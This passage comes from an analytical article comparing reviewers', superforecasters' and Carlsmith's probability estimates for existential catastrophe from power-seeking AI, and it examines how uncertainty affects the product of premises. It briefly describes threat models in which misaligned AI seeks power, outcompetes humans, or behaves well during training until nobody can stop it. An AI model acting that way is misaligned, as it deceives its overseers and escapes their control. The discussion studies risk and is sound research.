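The often-repeated range, from about 0.00002% to more than 77%, matches the spreadsheet. The low figure is Thorstad's and is the product of his six entries. The high figure is Nate Soares's lower bound, which he reached with a shorter chain because he objected to Carlsmith's division of the problem. The second anonymous reviewer gave only an upper limit of 0.001%, so their estimate could be below Thorstad's. Some of this reviewer's answers are also hard to interpret. The one for Timelines may have meant more than 0.99% instead of more than 99%, and the one for Catastrophe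 may come from a misreading of the premise.

Most reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their figures for each stage. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted arguments that multiply many stages. Lifland's 30% matches his product, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI higher, at 35–40%.

Seven of the twelve reviewers gave lower estimates than Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave higher ones. The median is just under 3%, and eight of the estimates are within the 0.1% to 40% range that Carlsmith considered for his own. The middle of the group is therefore fairly close to him, although this could be partly because Open Philanthropy looked for critics on both sides.

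### Which premises drive the differences

The six entries are multiplied together, so two people's figures should be compared by their ratio. Suppose two reviewers differ only on Disempowerment, with one at 0.5% and the other at 50%. Their products differ by a factor of 100. If they had said 50% and 99.5%, the gap in percentage points would be the same, but their products would differ by a factor of about two. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 10% to 100%.

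Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. The calculation below divides the spread in their products among the six premises. Each premise's share is the covariance between its log figures and the log products, divided by the variance of the log products. A premise has a large share if reviewers' figures for it differ by large ratios and those who rate it low also have low products. Thorstad is so far from the rest that the last two columns repeat the calculation without him.

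| Premise | Lowest and highest figure | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of the spread | Highest ÷ lowest, without Thorstad | Share, without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25%, 90% | 3.6 | 1% | 3.6 | 20% |
| Incentives | 20%, 90% | 4.5 | 9% | 1.8 | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1%, 80% | 800 | 48% | 5.3 | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 10%, 90% | 9 | 6% | 9 | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5%, 95% | 190 | 36% | 4.8 | 25% |
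| Catastrophe | 50%, 98% | 2 | under 1% | 2 | 11% |

Across all nine reviewers, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment account for 84% of the spread. Most of this concentration comes from one reviewer, Thorstad, so it is only weak evidence that the model is good at finding cruxes. His figure for Alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his figure for Disempowerment is 80 times lower. Together, these differences reduce his total by a factor of 32,000.

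Thorstad objected to a few specific steps. He wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness a system would need. He also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with so many different goals that systems with flawed goals will tend to seek it. And he doubted that people would lose power permanently. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists further ways to resist the argument, such as doubting that anyone could build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070. That was not his main doubt in the review, where he gave Timelines a probability of 75%.

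Very small probabilities have a large effect on this scale. If Thorstad had put Alignment difficulty at 1% instead of 0.1%, his total would have been ten times higher, and a questionnaire that asks for a loose sense of someone's opinion is poorly suited to distinguishing those two figures. One reader of Carlsmith's post laughed at the 0.00002%. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are legitimate in principle, but also found some of the numbers ridiculous.

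Without Thorstad, the same two premises still have the largest shares of the spread, but together they account for only half of it. Timelines and High-impact failures account for another 37%. Incentives is the only premise that adds very little to the spread, and it is the one where many reviewers gave the same figure as Carlsmith.

Of these eight reviewers, Garfinkel has the lowest product and Kokotajlo the highest. Their figures differ by a factor of 5 on Alignment difficulty, 3.2 on Disempowerment, 2.6 on Timelines, 1.8 on High-impact failures, 1.3 on Catastrophe and 1.1 on Incentives. Because Kokotajlo is higher on every premise, these moderate gaps multiply to make his product more than 100 times larger. If the two agreed on Alignment difficulty, their products would still differ by a factor of about 20.

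The gaps between reviewers look different in percentage points, which matter to someone who has to spend money. By that measure, Thorstad and Garfinkel almost agree, since both think the chance of catastrophe is below half a per cent. The twelve overall estimates average about 17%, if the two given as limits are counted at those limits. The estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 85% of that average.

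Reviewers with similar totals can also disagree widely, as Ruth and Omar did. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance to the Timelines premise, that APS systems would become feasible by 2070. If they do, his figures imply a risk of about 17%, with the missing Catastrophe premise treated as certain. That is twice Carlsmith's risk on the same assumption. The anonymous reviewer gave Timelines 90% but thought high-impact failures unlikely, so learning that Timelines was true would raise that reviewer's estimate only to 2.5%. Wallace also suspected that people will not learn how to build APS systems without learning a good deal about how such systems get their goals.

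### Aschenbrenner on competition and correction

The product of Aschenbrenner's six premise probabilities is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. His estimates are lower by a factor of 2.6 on Timelines, 2 on Disempowerment and 1.9 on Catastrophe, and he kept Carlsmith's numbers on the other three premises. He named correction and catastrophe as his main disagreements, although the largest gap is on Timelines. His timelines are connected to those disagreements, because he expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, when people would have more experience and better tools.

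He argued from how societies already handle dangerous agents, describing humanity as a collection of depraved individuals, groups and nations that keep each other in check. His main example was China, which in his view is badly misaligned, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and controls the world's second-largest military. Amazon also has great power and its own aims, but laws and markets mostly direct it towards things people want. A misaligned APS system would likewise face other AI systems, including narrow ones built for cyber defence, and governments could cut off its chip supply or bomb its data centres.

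Carlsmith replied that this answers a different fear from his. He was concerned that misaligned systems in general could outcompete people, even while competing with each other, and he was not assuming that one system would become stronger than everyone else. Humans also hold one another in check, but this has not helped chimpanzees keep any power. He imagined a world of powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them can defeat the others, and no human institution can compete with any of them.

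On his account, people could stay competitive either by learning to build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones or by relying on other advantages, such as good cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing armies. Carlsmith thought those other advantages would be at best a temporary fix while AI systems kept improving, and he guessed that the disagreement came mainly from different views of how much they could achieve. This question is narrower than the Disempowerment premise, and it emerged from the written exchange.

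The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could police each other. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another, even if alignment in general was hard. Carlsmith answered that giving a misaligned system this order requires controlling its incentives and opportunities, which is close to the original alignment problem. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith saw an obvious common cause, since everyone who builds an APS system will build a misaligned one if nobody has worked out how to align them.

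On Catastrophe, Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible aims and would probably win, so the systems that did take over would tend to be only slightly misaligned, for example by maximising economic output but neglecting opera. He compared this outcome to a victory for a political party one dislikes. Carlsmith thought that in most cases people would lose power because they could not stop it, and that a system indifferent to human values would be bad enough without being evil.

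Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his last two figures depended on which takeovers he counted under Disempowerment. He had mostly counted only those that would be catastrophic. Including milder ones would have raised that figure and lowered his figure for Catastrophe. The two figures multiply to 10% for him and 38% for Carlsmith. Comparing these products is more reliable than comparing their figures for either premise alone.

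His pessimistic scenarios required either a sudden jump in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time. He wrote that research into how likely these conditions are could substantially change his probability of disaster.

### Garfinkel on whether misaligned systems seek power

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel identified Alignment difficulty, which he put at 15%, as the most important disagreement. He accepted that most possible objectives would favour seizing power if a system pursued them perfectly, but he did not think one could infer much from this about the systems people are likely to train.

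Garfinkel imagined an AI system whose trainers penalise violence in many situations. They also want it to avoid fire exits, but the training environment has only one, so the system learns to avoid that door and later walks through others. The system is misaligned because it does something its makers did not want, but it still refuses to hurt anyone. Garfinkel saw no strong reason to think such cases would be rare. Human history did not worry him much either, because evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI trainers would almost never do so.

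He pointed out that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, whereas no sensible way of making trousers produces ones that explode. He thought it was still an open question whether a useful AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or trousers that explode. Carlsmith liked the example and said that if power-seeking turned out not to be a natural failure for APS systems, "things are really looking up".

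Carlsmith worried more about trainers rewarding good behaviour with a bad motive behind it than about them rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above everything else. If it understood its situation, it could behave well until nobody was able to stop it, and the training would reinforce the motive along with the behaviour. He acknowledged that this was a fairly specific story and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

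They did not resolve another dispute, over the word "planning". For Carlsmith, a system plans if it models the results of possible actions and uses those models to decide what to do. Garfinkel meant something more demanding, that a system can keep improving its decisions by running simulations, without learning anything new from the world. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. With its search procedure, it can find better moves when given more time, but without the search it relies only on its training to choose a move.

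After the reviews came out, Garfinkel wrote under Carlsmith's post that the two of them still had not understood each other's views on planning and its risks. Carlsmith then proposed separate names for two kinds of planning. Agentic planning is part of the definition of an APS system, so for a time the two men had been putting probabilities on premises that they read differently. The MTAIR team had feared the same problem with the term "mesa-optimizer".

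Garfinkel also found it hard to estimate High-impact failures and Disempowerment separately, because he did not know what sort of trillion-dollar disaster to imagine. His answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. That is about a fivefold difference, as large as his biggest gap with Kokotajlo on any premise.

### Kokotajlo on timelines and warning shots

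Kokotajlo and Carlsmith gave similar probabilities for Timelines, 77% and 65%, but that premise covers any date up to 2070, so it doesn't distinguish a system built in 2030 from one built in 2069. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Kokotajlo put the probability of APS systems by 2030 at 50% and took Carlsmith's to be about 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference was too small to matter for decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could well matter, especially if an early arrival is more dangerous.

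Kokotajlo first suspected that they disagreed about whether language models would keep improving with scale, which he called a possible double crux. But both expected the trends to continue for at least the next few tenfold increases in computing power. They disagreed instead about whether the resulting models would be APS systems or only excellent at predicting text and answering test questions. Neither possible crux is among the six premises.

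At least six of the twelve reviewers raised warning shots, early failures alarming enough to make people act before it is too late. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on them, and saw many ways a suitable one might fail to occur. Soares thought a system could do enormous damage and still be stoppable only if its abilities fell within a narrow range, and that civilisation would respond badly anyway. Carlsmith, in his replies to Aschenbrenner, also suspected that this range was narrow.

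The optimistic reviewers hoped that people would respond to warnings, but they applied this hope to different premises. The first anonymous reviewer expected warnings to prevent large disasters and put High-impact failures at 10%. Aschenbrenner kept 65% for that premise but thought people would respond to a frightening failure by shutting systems down, which lowered his figure for Disempowerment. Evidence about warning shots could therefore change the anonymous reviewer's estimate for the fourth premise and Aschenbrenner's for the fifth. Neel Nanda suggested giving warning shots their own variable.

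## Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters nearly the same questions that the twelve reviewers had answered. The superforecasters' median estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The largest difference by far was on Disempowerment.

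### How Good Judgment collected the forecasts

The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. It covered a review of Carlsmith's report, with forecasts for his premises. It also covered separate forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, would arrive and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential.

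Twenty-one superforecasters, each working alone, answered a survey in September 2022. The public spreadsheet of results lists ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The survey closely followed the reviewers' questionnaire but added a question about whether multiplying many stages biases the answer. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their figures. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast as the final figure.

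The final medians therefore cover more people than the original 21, and they could differ from the first-round medians even if none of the 21 changed their forecasts. The first round is better in that the forecasters could not copy one another, although they all had Carlsmith's report, which contained his figures. Seventeen of the 21 let Good Judgment publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts.

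### The two chains side by side

The table sets the final medians beside the figures in Carlsmith's report, with a running product for each.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
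| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | | 1% | |

The first three premises multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. But the superforecasters give a lower figure for High-impact failures, and at that point both sides give roughly a one in ten chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after such a disaster, where Carlsmith's last two figures multiply to 38% and the superforecasters' to 2%.

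Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters'. The logarithms of the six premises' ratios add up to the logarithm of the overall ratio, so they show how much each premise contributes to the gap. The calculation below uses the published medians, but neither Carlsmith nor Good Judgment made it. A negative share means the superforecasters gave the higher figure for that premise, which narrows the gap.

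| Premise | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Natural logarithm | Share of the net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −0.21 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −0.12 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.69 | −0.37 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 2.6 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8.0 | 2.08 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4 | 0.86 | 27% |
| All six | 24.6 | 3.20 | 100% |

The two products differ by a factor of 25, and Disempowerment accounts for about two thirds of that gap. The last three premises alone would make the difference 49-fold, but the first three partly offset them. Disempowerment accounts for a little over half of the 49-fold difference.

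The medians from September 2022 give a smaller gap, about sixfold, but Disempowerment again makes up 62% of it. High-impact failures is the second-largest contributor in both rounds. Catastrophe contributes much less in the first round, 12%, because the median for that premise was then 76.5%.

This disagreement looks more concentrated than the spread among the reviewers, where no premise accounted for more than a quarter once Thorstad was left out, but the two calculations compare different things. A median doesn't show how individual forecasters differed, so a large gap between Carlsmith and the median on one premise does not mean that each superforecaster disagreed with him mainly there.

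### Why the medians do not multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The difference need not be a mistake, because the forecaster with the median estimate for one premise usually doesn't have the median estimate for the next.

Ruth, Omar and Lena show how this happens. Their median figures for the three claims are 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, but their totals are 4%, 4% and 36%, with a median of 4%. The product of the medians can also be lower than the median total. Suppose three people consider two claims. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% to both. Both medians are 10%, so their product is 1%, but the three totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

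The product of the superforecasters' median figures for the premises was higher than their stated overall median in one round and lower in the other. In September 2022 the product was 0.9%, three times the stated overall median of 0.3%. Twenty of the 21 gave a usable figure for every premise, and when each person's figures are multiplied together, the median result is about 0.14%. Many of them gave one or two very low figures, which made their products tiny. But these fell on different premises, so they had little effect on the median for any single premise. One AI expert, for example, gave 0.001% to High-impact failures, and another gave 0.1% to Disempowerment.

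By May 2023 the stated figure was five times the product, perhaps partly because some people did not get their overall estimate by multiplying. In the first round, one AI expert put the overall risk at 5%, although that person's figures multiplied to 0.007%. Another gave 15% overall, with a product of 0.4%. The spreadsheet has no individual figures for the final round, so it is impossible to tell whether answers like these produced the difference or whether it arose because the product of medians can differ from the median of products.

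This makes it difficult to choose a number for decisions. The superforecasters' two possible answers, 0.2% and 1%, differ by a factor of five, as do their stated answer and Carlsmith's. Between the rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the stated median rose from 0.3% to 1%. The logarithmic split explains only the gap between the products, and no premise in the chain accounts for the remaining factor of five.

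However, superforecasters' low estimates do not depend on this chain of premises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%.

### Preventing a disaster and recovering from one

A forecaster can accept that alignment is hard and still think High-impact failures unlikely if they expect people to hold back flawed systems, give them few opportunities to do harm, or correct them after smaller failures. To give Disempowerment a low probability, the forecaster has to expect people to regain control even after prevention has failed and the systems have caused a trillion dollars in damage. Among the earlier reviewers, the first anonymous one relied on prevention, while Aschenbrenner relied more on recovery.

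In the first round, some superforecasters gave a low probability to High-impact failures, and some gave a low probability to Disempowerment. One AI expert gave 100% to Incentives and to Alignment difficulty, but 0.001% to High-impact failures. One non-expert gave 100% to Alignment difficulty and to High-impact failures, but 20% to Disempowerment. Seven of the 21 forecasters put High-impact failures below 10%, and nine put Disempowerment at 5% or less. Five did both and ten did neither, so the low medians do not reflect a view that everyone shared.

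The two subgroups also differed. The medians below are based on individual answers from September 2022, excluding any that were not single numbers.

| Premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |

The AI experts thought alignment was harder than the non-experts did, but they were much less inclined to expect misalignment to cause a disaster. The two groups gave almost the same estimates for Disempowerment. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so one or two different forecasters could have changed these medians a good deal. Still, the scepticism about Disempowerment does not seem to come from ignorance of AI, since the experts shared it.

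The wording of the premises helps explain a low figure for Disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, while Disempowerment requires almost all of humanity to lose power for good. A forecaster may think that AI systems could do many trillions of dollars of damage without coming near that outcome. Carlsmith had told Aschenbrenner that he suspected the range between a very damaging system and an unstoppable one was narrow. A figure of 40% is reasonable if he is right, but 5% is easier to defend if the range is wide.

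The 2070 deadline may also lower the figure. On one of the separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. That is nearly five times their estimate for catastrophe by 2070, which rises from 1% to about 1.25% if APS systems are assumed to be feasible by then. Some of them may have been more doubtful that people would lose power by 2070 than that they would ever lose it.

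That comparison is rough because AGI and APS systems are not the same. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070 but APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by then. Carlsmith noted that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a gap.

### A premise about values

Carlsmith wrote that he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise, Catastrophe, because it seemed to him substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics.

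Two people could agree on what would happen after AI systems took power and still disagree on this premise. If the systems kept people healthy and comfortable, filled the galaxy with flourishing artificial minds, and never let a human make an important decision again, one person might think humanity had lost nearly everything worth having, while another might think the future had gone rather well. No later observation would show which of them had made the better forecast, so a record of accurate predictions about elections or oil prices is no reason to trust a person's answer here. That the record is irrelevant is no reason to prefer Carlsmith's 95% either.

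The premise is partly empirical, because much depends on what the systems would do with their power. Someone who expects them to be only slightly misaligned, as Aschenbrenner did, can give a low figure without holding unusual values. Someone else may give a low figure because they take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. These cases call for different remedies, but a single percentage does not show which one applies.

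In the first round, answers to this premise fell into two camps. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a usable number, eleven answered 75% or more, seven answered 20% or less, and two answered 50%. Six of the seven low answers came from AI experts. The final median was 40%, though nobody in the first round had answered between 20% and 50%. The median may therefore reflect a compromise between the two views or a change in the balance of the group, and very few of the forecasters may hold a view close to it.

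Without the Catastrophe step, the remaining question is whether misaligned AI will permanently disempower almost everyone by 2070. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's figures to 5.4%, a gap of about ten to one. The Disempowerment step now accounts for 89% of the net difference. Separating out the ethical question makes the factual dispute clearer and lets an official who uses the model apply their own values at the last step.

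### When people accept the same considerations and weigh them differently

Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to the superforecasters partly because of the ethical premise and partly because their written arguments had not moved him much. But he saw a difficulty with judging them only by those arguments, because he thought much of the disagreement could be about "how much weight do you give to various considerations", more than about which considerations to include. He wrote that weighting is harder to argue about, but that it may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage.

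If he is right, finding the premise that divides people may not lead to a crux. His 40% for Disempowerment is odds of 2 to 3, while the superforecasters' 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so the odds differ by a factor of about 12.7. The whole gap could come from slight differences in how the two sides weigh five considerations they both accept, such as how well governments respond to disasters and how easily AI systems could copy themselves. Each difference would need to push their odds apart by a factor of 1.66. If research then settled one of the five entirely in Carlsmith's favour, the superforecasters would move only from 5% to about 8%.

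In this invented case, the two sides disagree mostly about one premise, but no single question within it is a crux for either side. They would have to settle several questions to make much difference. They would also have to notice that they weigh those questions differently, which they couldn't learn from a list of arguments for and against, because both sides would write much the same list.

Carlsmith's suggestion is a guess, and the project does not test it. His response to the reviews is consistent with the superforecasters mostly raising points he had already considered, but he might have responded the same way if they had explained themselves badly. Some differences were also about what terms meant. One AI expert answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". The double answers were distorting the median in the spreadsheet, so Carlsmith averaged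 them. The expert may never have held the resulting estimate of 0.054% for High-impact failures under either definition. Better definitions could resolve this kind of difference, but not a difference in weights.

One way to choose between people who weigh the same considerations differently is to compare how accurate they have been on similar questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in the risks concerned, to forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' weights to the specialists', or the reverse. It is also a weak guide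 to accuracy about 2070, because the questions covered about three years at most and many had nothing to do with AI.

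## What the MTAIR team found when it rebuilt Carlsmith's model

Members of the MTAIR team returned to numerical modelling in 2023, using the structure of Carlsmith's argument instead of their own much larger map. Reviewers had already given probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander described the new model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). They thought the reviewers' estimates varied too much for any average of them to support a credible cost-benefit calculation. They also showed that being less sure of each premise can falsely make catastrophe look less likely, or more likely if the model instead lists what people need to survive.

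### Sliders, reviewers and weights

The first page of the model has a slider for the probability of each of the six premises. The model multiplies these probabilities and shows the running product after each stage. In one example the result was 0.37%. Martin, Chrisman and Englander remarked that this might look like a huge risk for such an extreme outcome, but that many AI safety specialists would consider it ultra-optimistic. Users can keep 2070 as the deadline or have another date in mind, because the date affects only their guesses, not the calculation.

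The team again used Analytica, but this time it put the model on the web, where anyone could change the assumptions. A menu lets the user switch to the figures of Carlsmith or any reviewer, or compare several sets side by side. Some results are blank because a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the way Carlsmith divided the problem.

The team also wanted to represent doubts that aren't about any one premise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists had agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. To Martin, Chrisman and Englander, this suggested a more general distrust of arguments for AI risk. A sceptic may find no particular flaw in a chain of premises but still think that such abstract arguments usually turn out wrong, and none of the six sliders is the right place to record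 that opinion.

The authors therefore added outside-view arguments, drawn from five sets of comparisons:

- the arrival of a more intelligent species, which could displace humans as humans have displaced other animals
- past predictions of human extinction
- claims that the present is the most important period in history
- long-range forecasts made without feedback on their accuracy
- predictions that a technology would transform society

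The first of these comparisons makes catastrophe seem more plausible, while the poor record of extinction predictions makes it seem less so. One explanation the authors gave for that record is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster. For example, if someone warns that a dam will burst unless engineers repair it, a listener who treats this as a forecast that the dam will burst is assuming that nobody will repair it.

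Users rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the outside-view arguments point to catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give the six premises. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1. If a user gave the premises a weight of 3, and the premises gave 5% and the outside view 1% (invented figures), a simple weighted average would be (3 × 5% + 1 × 1%) / 4 = 4%. Users can also give more weight to reviewers they trust.

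The MTAIR team called its outside-view approach simplistic and thought it almost impossible to merge an inside view with an outside view in any deep way. The weights make a user's judgement visible, but users still have to decide whether a weight of 3 is better than 1.

### The precedent of the oil platforms

Martin, Chrisman and Englander hoped a model would help people on opposite sides of the debate talk to each other. They had seen writers dismiss opponents as "AI doomers" or "AI accelerationists", and they thought each side interpreted the evidence within a framework the other did not share.

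Their precedent was Rigs-to-Reefs, a project to decide how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. By their account, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, marine biologists and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. A model then focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Of the 22 organisations involved, 20 agreed on the same plan, and the California legislature voted almost unanimously to make it law.

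No comparable agreement appears to have followed the AI model, perhaps because the two cases differ. The organisations in California had to choose what to do with particular platforms, and they could prefer the same plan even if they disagreed about the chance of some side effect. The AI model calculates the probability of a catastrophe but does not compare plans, although the team also hoped that such models would help people estimate the value of policies. Its users were individuals visiting a web page, not opposing organisations that needed a joint decision. The California case is therefore better evidence about using a model to choose between options than about using one to agree on a probability.

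### A curve through the reviewers' answers

Experts' probability estimates differ more on AI risk than in most fields. Martin, Chrisman and Englander noted that one AI expert may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. An expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. After considering the reviewers' figures, they wrote that any expected utility based on an aggregate of these probabilities would be hard to defend as credible.

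Critics outside the project have similar doubts. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting AI risk as an academic activity and allows that it may help companies. But it argues that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

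The MTAIR team dealt with the variation by building it into the model. In place of a single probability for each premise, the model can use a distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers, as if they were a sample from a larger population of experts. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each answer p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale 10% becomes −2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes +2.2.
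2. Fit a bell curve for each premise, centred on the reviewers' median answer and as wide as the variance of their log odds implies. Converted back to probabilities, this is a logit-normal distribution, and it never goes below 0% or above 100%.
3. Draw one value at random for each premise, multiply the six, and repeat many times.

The MTAIR team called the resulting spread "meta-uncertainty". A wide curve can mean either that confident people disagree or that one person is unsure what to answer. The curve fitted to the reviewers shows disagreement, but users can also apply the same width to their own estimates to show how unreliable their guesses feel. The team admitted that this amounts to being uncertain about one's own beliefs, but thought the width was still informative because it indicates how far someone's opinion might move in response to new evidence.

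Martin, Chrisman and Englander reported a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, which seems to conflict with their fitted distribution, half of which lies below 1%. The 9.15% appears to come from multiplying the reviewers' median answers to each question. For the nine reviewers who answered every question, those medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. Multiplying each of the nine reviewers' own answers first, then taking the median of the results, gives 3.5%.

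The fitted distribution has an even lower median because it represents imaginary experts whose six answers come from six separate draws. Each draw could produce a very low answer, and one such answer is enough to make the whole product small. Thorstad's extreme answers add to the effect by widening the curves for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment.

The curve does not fit the actual reviewers very well. The authors took it to mean that half of experts would put the risk below 1% and one in ten would put it above 17% (a figure they gave elsewhere as 15%). Among the nine reviewers, three had products below 1% and two had products above 17%. Nine people are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but the curve also has too few high estimates because the model draws the six answers independently.

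The authors also dated the reviews to August 2022, although Carlsmith had published most of them the year before. The mistake does not affect their calculations.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true. Someone thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and sees no connection between the premises. This gives four equally likely combinations of probabilities.

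| First premise | Second premise | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the last column is 25%, and the median is 9%. If this person had given each premise a single probability of 50%, the product would also have been 25%. Their uncertainty about the premises left the mean unchanged but lowered the median by almost two thirds.

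The gap grows with the number of premises. With six premises, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the mean is 1.6% but the median is 0.07%. More than half of that mean comes from the one combination out of 64 in which all six are 90%.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander found the same pattern when they started with Carlsmith's own estimates and gradually widened the curve around each one. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% and was still falling at the end of their graph. The mean hardly changed. It drifted down slightly because they had kept each premise's median fixed, and a premise at 95% has much more room to fall than to rise. When they kept each premise's mean fixed instead, the overall mean was stable.

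The mean gives the overall probability of catastrophe. In 400 possible futures, 100 for each row of the table, catastrophe happens in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or 25%. An insurer that used the median would collect enough to pay for 36 catastrophes but would have to pay for 100. The median would also stay at 9% if the last row were 10% or 99% instead of 81%, even though the danger would be very different.

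Suppose instead that people survive only if two safeguards both work, and that each has a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The same arithmetic then gives the chance of survival, so the results for catastrophe are reversed.

| | Chance of catastrophe if each premise or safeguard is put at 50% | Mean, if unsure between 10% and 90% | Median, if unsure between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both premises | 25% | 25% | 9% |
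| Survival needs both safeguards | 75% | 75% | 91% |

People who report medians would conclude that their uncertainty makes the world safer in one model and more dangerous in the other. Martin, Chrisman and Englander asked whether, by this reasoning, research into the risk would make catastrophe more likely by reducing uncertainty. They called this paradox an illusion because the mean stays the same in both models.

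Rewording the premises does not produce the reversal. If "developers fail to fix the fault" becomes "developers fix the fault", a 10% chance of failure becomes a 90% chance of success, and the four risks are still 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The reversal requires a different claim about the world: that one failure is enough for disaster. The authors thought people should be uncertain about which structure is right, and adding uncertainty to the probabilities does not settle that question.

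### The claim that uncertainty lowers the risk

The team was responding to Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which had drawn a reassuring conclusion from the same effect. Bates argued that people who multiply uncertain probabilities without modelling the uncertainty overestimate the danger. He published it under the pseudonym Froolow and entered it in a 2022 contest run by the FTX Future Fund, which was offering prizes for arguments that would change its estimates.

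Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone would invent AGI, and a new question separated accidents from deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer to each question. About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

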